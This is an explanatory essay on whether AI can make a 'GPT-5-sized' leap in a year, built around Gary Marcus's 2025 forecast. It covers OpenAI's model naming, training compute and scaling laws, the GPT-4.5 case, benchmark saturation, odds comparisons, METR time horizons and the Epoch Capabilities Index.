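# Can AI make a GPT-5-sized leap in one year, and who decides that it has?

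## The forecast and what its words mean

Around New Year 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, published *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025). His last prediction was that there could continue to be no "GPT-5 level" model throughout 2025. He defined the term as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". GPT-5 was the expected name for the successor to GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released in March 2023. OpenAI had not set a release date for GPT-5.

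Marcus sorted his list by confidence and put only this forecast and one of a large cyberattack, in which generative AI would play an important part, under the heading "Low confidence, but worth discussing". He gave neither a probability. He thought that more models like o1, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, might come instead of the leap. Such models would be quite good at tasks for which developers can make high-quality synthetic data (computer-generated training examples), but only incrementally better than GPT-4 at other tasks.

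A GPT-5-sized leap would fall well short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Marcus separately forecast with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025. A few days into January, he added in *AGI isn't coming in 2025* (Marcus, 2025) that he expected even a model worthy of the GPT-5 name to fail his criteria for AGI.

### GPT numbers, benchmarks and reasoning models

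GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous amount of writing. OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018 and has numbered its main models since. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Many people treat each whole number as a generation, a group of models that together make one step in capability. OpenAI also released models between the whole numbers, such as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in late 2022, and GPT-4o.

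A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available when it is released, regardless of its maker or version number. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released on 17 November 2026 and scored 62 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. It scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks earlier, but OpenAI kept 6 as the main version number. Claude Fable 5.2, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, led the same index with 65, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026).

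Such comparisons rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score near the top, because it no longer shows differences between them. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a 98% score to claim that FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is saturated.

o1 was an early reasoning model: a language model that its developers train, by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning the model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where a computer can do the grading. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a sum has a known answer, so developers can produce problems and correct worked solutions in bulk. Nobody has an equally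 cheap and reliable check for a legal memo or a short story. That difference is the ground for Marcus's guess that progress would be strong in some domains and slight in others. OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024 but had not released it when he wrote. GPT-5 later joined the two lines of work: the launch statement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), presents it as uniting GPT-4o with the o-series reasoning models.

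Forecasting platforms turn guesses like Marcus's into numbers. On Metaculus, users state how likely an event is, or give a range of dates for it, and the site combines their answers into one community forecast. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions. When the event happens or the deadline passes, the platform applies the question's written rules and declares an outcome, which forecasters call the resolution. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), for example, drew 113 forecasters. Their last median date was 12 August 2025, with half of the probability between 3 August and 3 September, and the answer was 7 August.

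### A size, a breadth, a judge and a deadline

Marcus's bracket specifies a size ("huge"), a breadth ("across the board") and a judge ("community consensus"), and the words "throughout 2025" add a deadline. The forecast could fail only if a model met all of these conditions, which favours the forecaster. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a huge advance in 2025, an 80% chance to such an advance also being broad, and an 80% chance to a community agreeing about it before the year ended. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, even though this person thought each step was likely.

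"Huge" does not set a measurable threshold. "GPT-5 level" did not set one either, although it refers to a particular model, because that model did not yet exist. The label could only stand for an expectation, and Marcus used it that way. In January 2025, he granted that o3 was a real advance over GPT-4 in some domains but doubted that it was the leap "people would expect of the name GPT-5".

That expectation had been building for a long time. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) opened on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out and nearly twenty-nine months before OpenAI announced GPT-5. In 2024 the investor Nat Friedman spoke of a "post-4, pre-5 era", in which companies improved their existing models while they prepared the next large pre-training run. Friedman thought that such a run took about three years, and from this Pike calculated in *Pushing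 the Frontier* that the GPT-5 era would begin in early 2026. Marcus himself wrote *What to expect when you're expecting* before the model's release by taking his December 2022 essay about GPT-4, replacing the 4 with a 5 throughout and trimming a few lines.

*Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports having expected a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is probably the closest the term ever had to a shared standard. OpenAI executives instead compared models to levels of schooling. Marcus's *GPT-5… now arriving Gate 8, Gate 9, Gate 10* reported that Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, spoke in mid-2024 of "PhD-level" models some eighteen months away. On the day GPT-5 came out, chief executive Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model* (2025). School levels rank models but don't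 measure the distance between them, so nobody can use them to work out whether one step was larger than another.

The size condition also leaves out price. Marcus counted o3's rumoured cost of $1,000 per query against the model, although his definition does not mention cost. This omission has since become more important. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A judge could call that a small advance based on the score or a large one based on the cost.

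Judging breadth requires deciding which domains make up "the board" and how many of them may lag. OpenAI calls GPT-5 "smarter across the board" and lists mathematics, science, finance and law. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found the same model marginally better than its predecessors for some uses and worse for others. A strict reading would disqualify a model that stagnates in even one domain, while a loose one would require only a high average, so a model that gains 50 points in mathematics, 50 in programming and 5 in writing may pass with an average gain of 35. Marcus meant something closer to the strict reading, since he wanted to exclude this kind of uneven profile. His own alternative was a model that is strong only where good synthetic data exists.

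The condition about who judges the model is the most open to interpretation. Marcus did not identify the community. It could be AI researchers, paying users, forecasters or people who argue about AI on social media, and these groups use models for different things. He also did not say how much agreement counts as a consensus. If the community splits evenly, there is no consensus, so on a literal reading the forecast comes true however good the model is.

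Other people have chosen simpler judges for similar questions:

- A name. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) resolved Yes on 8 August 2025, one day after the launch.
- A company's own classification. *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?*, a small prediction market (a site where users bet on outcomes), uses Marcus's phrase for any model that OpenAI officially places in the GPT-5 family or a later one.
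- A score. A survey about AI progress in 2025 included the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best result stood at 72% at the outset. Many forecasters expected something close to 90%, and the year ended nearer 80%, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* recounts.

Anyone can check a forecast of a score and measure how far off it was, but a forecast of a model's name depends on the developer, which has its own reasons for using a big number or holding it back. Marcus has also used names as evidence. In the post that contains the forecast, he observed that OpenAI had produced nothing in 2024 that it considered worthy of the GPT-5 label, and earlier that year he had guessed that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were attempts at GPT-5 that fell short of the name. His forecast for 2025 doesn't leave the decision to the company, which makes sense given how companies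 describe their own products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" on launch day, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The drawback of not relying on the company is that no identifiable person or organization decides instead, and no one publishes a ruling.

The deadline of 31 December 2025 does not settle what has to happen by then. An announcement, a release to selected customers and a release to the public can fall in different years. Marcus also predicted that OpenAI would keep previewing products months or even years before they were widely available at an accessible price, and o3 was an example at the time. Metaculus' *Will there be a "GPT-5 level" model, as judged by community consensus* (2025) settled this part by asking about a model "released by December 31, 2025". The timing of the verdict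 is still open, because users need weeks or months to learn what a model can do. If an extraordinary model were released in the last week of December, the deadline would pass before any consensus about it had formed.

### A level by a date, or a gain within a year

Marcus's sentence combines two questions. The level question is whether, by the end of 2025, any model is far enough above GPT-4 to count as GPT-5 level. The gain question is whether AI can advance by that much within a single year. The words "continue to be no" fit the level question, while "leap forward" suggests the gain question. The answers can differ because GPT-4 was already twenty-one months old when 2025 began, and other models had since improved on it.

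Suppose, for example, that GPT-4 scores 100 on an invented scale and everyone agrees that a GPT-5-level model needs 130, a rise of 30 points. The table shows the best score of any model through 2025 under four hypothetical histories.

| History | Best score, 1 January 2025 | Best score, 31 December 2025 | A model at 130 by the deadline? | A gain of 30 within 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 118 | 132 | Yes | No (14) |
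| Near standstill, then a jump | 102 | 134 | Yes | Yes (32) |
| Slow climb | 108 | 121 | No | No (13) |
| Early arrival | 131 | 137 | Yes, before the year began | No (6) |

In the steady climb, a GPT-5-level model exists at the end of the year, and the forecast fails if the community agrees. Yet only 14 of the 32 points came in 2025, and the rest came earlier. The gain question is stricter than the level question, because any history that gives a Yes to the gain question also gives a Yes to the level question. The record never falls and starts the year at 100 or higher, so a gain of 30 always ends at 130 or above.

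Whether a leap has occurred also depends on which twelve months are counted. Suppose the best score is 100 at the start of 2024, 104 in mid-2024, 119 at the end of 2024, 134 in mid-2025 and 136 at the end of 2025. The field gains 30 points from mid-2024 to mid-2025, which is a GPT-5-sized leap in one year. But it gains only 19 points in calendar 2024 and 17 in calendar 2025, so someone who counts by calendar year would find no such leap.

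A single launch is a poor guide to either answer. Suppose again that progress is a steady climb, and that OpenAI releases a model that scores 132 a week after a competitor has reached 129. The new model is 32 points better than GPT-4 but only 3 points better than what users could get the week before, and many of them will be disappointed. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* made a related point after that model's launch, arguing that GPT-5 was no big step up from GPT-4 but that this did not mean AI progress had stalled.

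Taken literally, Marcus's forecast was about the level AI would reach, not how much it would improve during the year. He predicted that a certain kind of model would still not exist, and he defined it by comparison with GPT-4, without mentioning the best model of December 2024. His forecast could therefore fail in a year of ordinary progress if enough progress had accumulated since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Finding out how fast AI can improve requires measuring the year's gain separately, with a starting score from January as well as a final one from December.

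## What makes a model a new generation

Some people identify a new generation by the developer's name for the model, some by the amount of computation used to train it, and some by whether the developer trained it in a new way. Up to GPT-4, a higher number in the name also meant far more computation, so the choice of rule hardly mattered. That changed between September 2024 and August 2025, when OpenAI released o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

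### The developer's name

A model's name is easy to check, but it is a company's branding decision. When o1 came out, Bob McGrew, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, said, "I think we're terrible at naming, traditionally," as quoted by the technology writer Siegler. By early 2025 OpenAI offered nine models at once. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, joked that "the model with the biggest number is mostly not the best", according to *On GPT-4.5* (Mowshowitz, 2025).

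One name can also cover several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a "unified system" with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller version. Two people who tried GPT-5 may therefore have used different models, which matters if their opinions are counted toward a consensus.

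### A hundred times more compute

GPT version numbers were more informative while OpenAI tied them to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said on a company podcast in April 2025 that, by convention, each major GPT number stands for a 100-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the same figure for past whole-number generations. A half number stands for a tenfold increase, because two tenfold increases multiply to a hundredfold one.

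OpenAI counts in multiples because of how language models respond to compute. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the "loss" measures how badly it did: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that really came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have found that loss falls roughly as a power of compute, a relationship known as a scaling law:

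loss = a × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of smaller models. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05 and a model starts with a loss of 2.00. Training with ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which brings it down to 1.78. Training with 100 times more compute multiplies the original loss by about 0.79, which brings it down to 1.59, a fall of 21%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from 13.5% to 16.8% with ten times the compute and to 20.4% with 100 times. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the original compute, or about a million times.

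Many versions of the law include a floor on the loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and only the loss above it shrinks. With a floor of 1.00, the same hundredfold increase lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.79.

The law lets a company predict a model's loss before paying for the training run, but not how useful the model will be. On the podcast, OpenAI's staff could only say that lower loss helps in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". There is therefore no formula for predicting from a compute budget whether a model will make Marcus's "huge" leap.

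Growth in compute can be used to estimate how long a generation takes. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years and a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, close to the three years Nat Friedman gives for a large pre-training run. If a generation means 100 times more compute, a year brings about a third of one on the multiplicative scale that OpenAI uses. A full generation would fit into a year only if companies expanded their training runs much faster than they have been.

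This test is hard to apply because outsiders usually have to guess the compute numbers, and even insiders may count differently. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Chen was asked about naming and described the steps between GPT numbers in terms of both added compute and "efficiency improvements." Suppose a company performs four times as many operations in training, and better methods make each one worth 2.5 of the old ones. The company can call this a tenfold increase, while someone who estimates compute from its chips and training time will find a fourfold one.

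### A new way of training

In September 2024, OpenAI started a series of models numbered separately from GPT. In *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) called the model a new level of capability in complex reasoning and said it was "resetting the counter back to 1". The reinforcement learning that made o1 a reasoning model was new. OpenAI also said it would keep developing GPT models alongside the new series. It then had two sequences of numbers for two ways of improving a model, with no rule for converting one into the other.

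Defining a new generation by new training methods can capture progress that a count of training operations misses. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists o3, from the same series, among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, far short of a hundredfold increase.

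But a new method may help with some tasks and do little for others. In the same announcement, OpenAI expected GPT-4o to remain more capable "for many common cases" in the near term, partly because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or accept files. The programmer Willison (2024) warned in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* against treating the release as simply the next step up from GPT-4o, since its better reasoning came with higher costs and other trade-offs. Such a model could begin a new technical era and still fail Marcus's "across the board" condition.

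There is also no natural threshold for novelty. Developers change their methods with every model, and OpenAI said that it had used new supervision techniques for GPT-4.5 too, without restarting its model numbering. Somebody has to judge which changes are big enough, and people tend to do so after seeing the results. This limits the test's value for forecasting. Analysts can follow the construction plans and budgets behind compute growth years ahead, but a new training method may become public only on the day a company releases the product. Forecasters can use the information after that. From September 2024, they knew that companies had found another way to turn compute into better answers, and that GPT-5 might depend on it.

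### GPT-4.5, half a generation

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a "research preview" and called it its largest model yet. It was a big bet on the older method of pre-training at greater scale. Chen told Kantrowitz that the model sat at the "next order of magnitude". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried the model for a few days before launch, wrote that it used ten times more pre-training compute than GPT-4, according to Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. In the GPT-4.5 system card, a document about the model's safety testing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times, which taken literally is a claim about efficiency, not the amount of compute used.

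Independent estimates provide only a loose check on the tenfold claim. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, shows how such an increase could happen. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) multiplied by the amount of text, so five times the parameters and twice the text would be enough. Lambert stressed that nobody had released figures to confirm this. A forum post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of two open models that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is probably more than ten times GPT-4's compute. These estimates are too rough to overturn the tenfold claim, but the true increase could be quite different.

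OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
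| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | not given |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, by 4 to 27 points. But the small model in the last column, which was trained to reason, did better than GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had released, in science, mathematics and one of the two programming tests. GPT-4.5 had a clear advantage in factual knowledge, which a big network has more room to store.

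These gains matched or exceeded what earlier scale-ups would predict. According to Mowshowitz, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, recalled that a tenfold increase in compute had typically added about 10 points on GPQA. GPT-4.5 gained almost 18 over GPT-4o. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, makes a more careful comparison using eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes. Meta released them within eight months of 2024, too short a time for training methods to change much, so the differences in their scores mostly reflect compute. Extending their trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute gave a prediction that GPT-4.5 met or exceeded. The comparison probably favors GPT-4.5, however, because OpenAI had nearly two years after GPT-4 to improve its data and methods as well as its scale.

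Users were much less impressed. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to, and in his blind public poll, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-4.5's in four of five rounds. Willison noted that GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $150 per million of output, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Lambert concluded that scaling to this size had not produced a clear jump in the capabilities that people measure. Some experienced users loved the model's writing and humour, and the economist Tyler Cowen considered himself more positive than almost anyone he had read. Mowshowitz also liked it, but told readers that it was not the quantum leap they might have hoped for.

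OpenAI had added to the confusion about how to classify GPT-4.5. In the first version of the system card, it stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", even though it was the company's biggest, because it scored below o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI soon removed the sentence in a revised version.

Part of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 may come from what people compared it with. Karpathy remembered similar trouble, two years earlier, finding prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. One reader of Mowshowitz's review argued that recent models such as GPT-4o might already have used four or five times the compute of the original GPT-4, in which case GPT-4.5 used only three or four times as much as they did. With the exponent from the example above, a threefold increase lowers the loss by just 5%. If this is right, users got half a generation of improvement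 in several steps and noticed only the last step. But the reader's numbers are guesses, and another reader replied that a large improvement over the original GPT-4 should have been obvious anyway.

### Was GPT-4.5 meant to be GPT-5?

Some observers believe that GPT-4.5 was a failed GPT-5, and their best evidence is a shared code name. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 on an OpenAI project "officially called GPT-5 and code-named Orion", according to an extract in *GPT-5*, a timeline on Alan Thompson's site LifeArchitect. The newspaper reported that the project had been under way for more than eighteen months and that Microsoft had expected to see it around mid-2024. Fortune (2025) reported two months later that Orion was the internal name of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also thinks it likely that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.

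This remains speculation about what OpenAI intended, and one objection is that a tenfold increase in compute is exactly half a step under the convention. When Kantrowitz asked why the model wasn't GPT-5, Chen answered that its compute and efficiency gains matched what the company would expect of a 4.5, "so we want to name it what it is". OpenAI may have planned the smaller step all along. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary of the OpenAI podcast, says the team aimed from the outset for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. This is weak evidence, however, because the summary paraphrases recollections offered after the launch.

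Both stories could be true. OpenAI might have used "GPT-5" as a working title for its next big model and settled on 4.5 once it saw the result. The reason for the change still matters to forecasters. If OpenAI withheld the number because the model was disappointing, then a later model that gets the number has passed some internal test of quality, and its name is weak evidence of a leap. If the company simply applied a compute rule, the name indicates only how much computation went into the model, not how good it is. Chen's explanation favours the compute rule, but OpenAI broke that rule less than six months later when it released GPT-5.

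### A higher number with less compute

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken around 10^27 FLOP if the model had followed the pattern of its predecessors. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than the one before.

Epoch AI's explanation starts with the low cost of scaling up post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training. Epoch AI's rough figures for GPT-4.5 are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million and, Epoch AI estimates,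 help at least as much with the new reasoning techniques. By the same estimate, those techniques let a developer cut pre-training to about a tenth without losing performance, so a model costing $22 million could match one costing $202 million. Epoch AI warns that the saving varies by benchmark and that its estimate rests on limited data.

OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, rather than to a smaller model, and got something better still, but Epoch AI's explanation is that it lacked the time. Post-training requires many experiments, which run more slowly on a larger model, and it uses up high-quality training problems, which take time to collect. OpenAI was short of both time and problems while Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at programming. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, told Transformer he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one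 of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI therefore preferred a smaller model that was ready by August to a larger one later.

The argument is plausible, but it is a reconstruction by outsiders and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear where a training run ends. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Lambert suspected that GPT-4.5 had already done this for OpenAI. Counting the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total could reverse the ranking.

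GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider mismatch between training compute and capability. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that level but did not clearly outperform its rivals. Forecasts based only on training compute would have missed much of the improvement and predicted some that did not happen.

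Epoch AI expected total training compute to start climbing again, with GPT-6 using much more than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless companies ran short of good data and problems to train on. By one estimate, compute for reasoning-based post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, if it started at one hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up after eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total.

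GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026, a year after that forecast. Its number cannot confirm the forecast, because OpenAI had already moved to the next whole number with GPT-5 without using more compute. Confirming it would require an estimate of Astra's training compute, made under a rule set beforehand for whether to include the compute of any models that produced its training data.

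## Measuring the size of a jump

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a model that scores 86% can gain at most 14 more points on that test, however much it improves. This limit was at the centre of a dispute after GPT-5's launch. The magazine *New Scientist* wrote that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, and took this as a sign of slowing progress. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked the reporter, Alex Wilkins, which benchmarks he meant, he gave two examples:

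| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 44% | 86% | a few points more |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replies that no model could have repeated GPT-4's gains on these tests. GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU and 67 on HumanEval, which left later models only 14 and 33 points to gain, respectively. Both tests were saturated before GPT-5 came out. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU and the smaller o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval. Epoch AI says benchmarks typically saturate in one to three years. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so a test that suits the start of a generation may be useless by the end of it.

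The highest score a model can get may be below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. If 10% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless model scores about 90%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version and 40% for Tier 4, and Epoch AI rescales the old scores to account for these errors. The baseline can also be above 0%, since a model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets about 25%.

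### From points to odds

Even when scores are well below the ceiling, equal gains in points are not equal advances. One way to compare them is by odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rise from 50% to 55% increases the odds by 22%, from 1 to 1.22. A rise from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19, and halves the number of mistakes.

GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, which is odds of 67/33, or 2.0. GPT-5 scored 93.4%, which is odds of 93.4/6.6, or 14.2, so it multiplied the odds by seven. On MMLU, GPT-4 had raised GPT-3's odds from 0.79 to 6.1, a factor of 7.8. Two of Wilkins's own examples, a 42-point gain on MMLU and a 26-point gain on HumanEval, are therefore nearly the same size in odds.

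Odds also cause problems at both ends of a test's scale. GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, which gives odds of zero, so GPT-4's gain has no finite ratio. Near the top, a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, but it may come from a single question in a hundred, and the answer key for that question may be wrong. Converting scores to odds spreads out the compressed part of the scale, but it cannot recover differences that a saturated test did not measure.

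Obsolete answered Wilkins with tests on which GPT-4's generation still had much room to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo, an update from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of hard math problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro, a more powerful version of GPT-5. These gains are large, but they come from tests that GPT-4's generation was bad at, just as Wilkins's came from tests that GPT-3 was bad at. The gap between two models' scores is largest when one model is below a test's middle range and the other is above it, so either side can make its preferred jump look bigger by choosing the test.

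### Epoch AI's comparison of the two jumps

Epoch AI tried to compare the jumps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 fairly by using different benchmarks for each. It looked for benchmarks that people in AI cited widely between the two models' releases, and favoured those on which the older model struggled. It then subtracted the older model's score from the newer one's, and found dramatic improvements in both cases.

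The selection rule made that result likely. A test the older model did badly on has plenty of room for improvement, and researchers are more likely to keep citing it if new models make progress on it. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 could solve many kinds of problem that GPT-4 couldn't, but it can't show which jump was larger, because nobody knows how a 50-point gain on one set of tests compares with a 50-point gain on another.

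Epoch AI calls the method naive and the choice of benchmarks subjective, and it notes that counting raw points gives a rise from 90% to 95% the same weight as one from 50% to 55%. It also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used a June 2023 update for GPQA Diamond and a set of hard mathematics problems, and an April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo model for a mock version of the AIME competition. Since these later models were probably better than the original, the comparison likely understates GPT-5's gain on these tests.

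To compare all three models on a single scale, Epoch AI used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, or 5.2 doublings, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, or 4.6 doublings. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, an average of 6.6 months per doubling. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was shorter, and the average fell to 6.2 months. By this measure, GPT-5's jump was slightly smaller than GPT-4's, but progress was slightly faster.

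These differences are too small to rely on. METR later revised its tasks, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. Obsolete gives METR's earlier estimate for GPT-3 as nine seconds. An increase from nine seconds to 4 minutes makes GPT-4's jump 27-fold, which reverses the order of the two jumps. This comparison mixes two versions of the measure, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5's jump was larger, but it does support the weaker claim that the two jumps were broadly similar in size on METR's tasks.

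Many people who remember GPT-4's arrival had been using GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. By Obsolete's figures, the time horizon rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to five minutes for GPT-4. That is about three doublings, clearly fewer than between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few benchmarks remain useful long enough to compare models released several years apart, but many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) uses those overlaps to put all the models on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single score for each model from many benchmarks.

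Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score climbs along an S-shaped curve, steeply at first and then more slowly as it approaches 100%. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α.

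Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.2. Model P scores 50% on the easy test. Model Q scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. Model R has taken only the hard test and scores 88%.

- An 88% score means odds of 7.3. The natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, and dividing by the slope of 0.2 gives 10, so Q is 10 points above P.
- The same calculation on the hard test puts R 10 points above Q.
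- R is therefore 20 points above P, although they have no test in common.

Researchers don't know the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also produces a range of plausible values for each model. This version includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative.

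Epoch AI shows the effect of slope by comparing two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The scores at 140 and 150 below are Epoch AI's, and those at 160 and 170 follow from the same formula.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
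|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | about 76% | about 96% |
| 170 | about 88% | about 99% |

Each row is 10 capability points above the one before. These equal steps raise the ARC-AGI score by 47 points, then 24, then about 3. Someone who watched only that benchmark would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

The ECI has no maximum, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when it launched the index.

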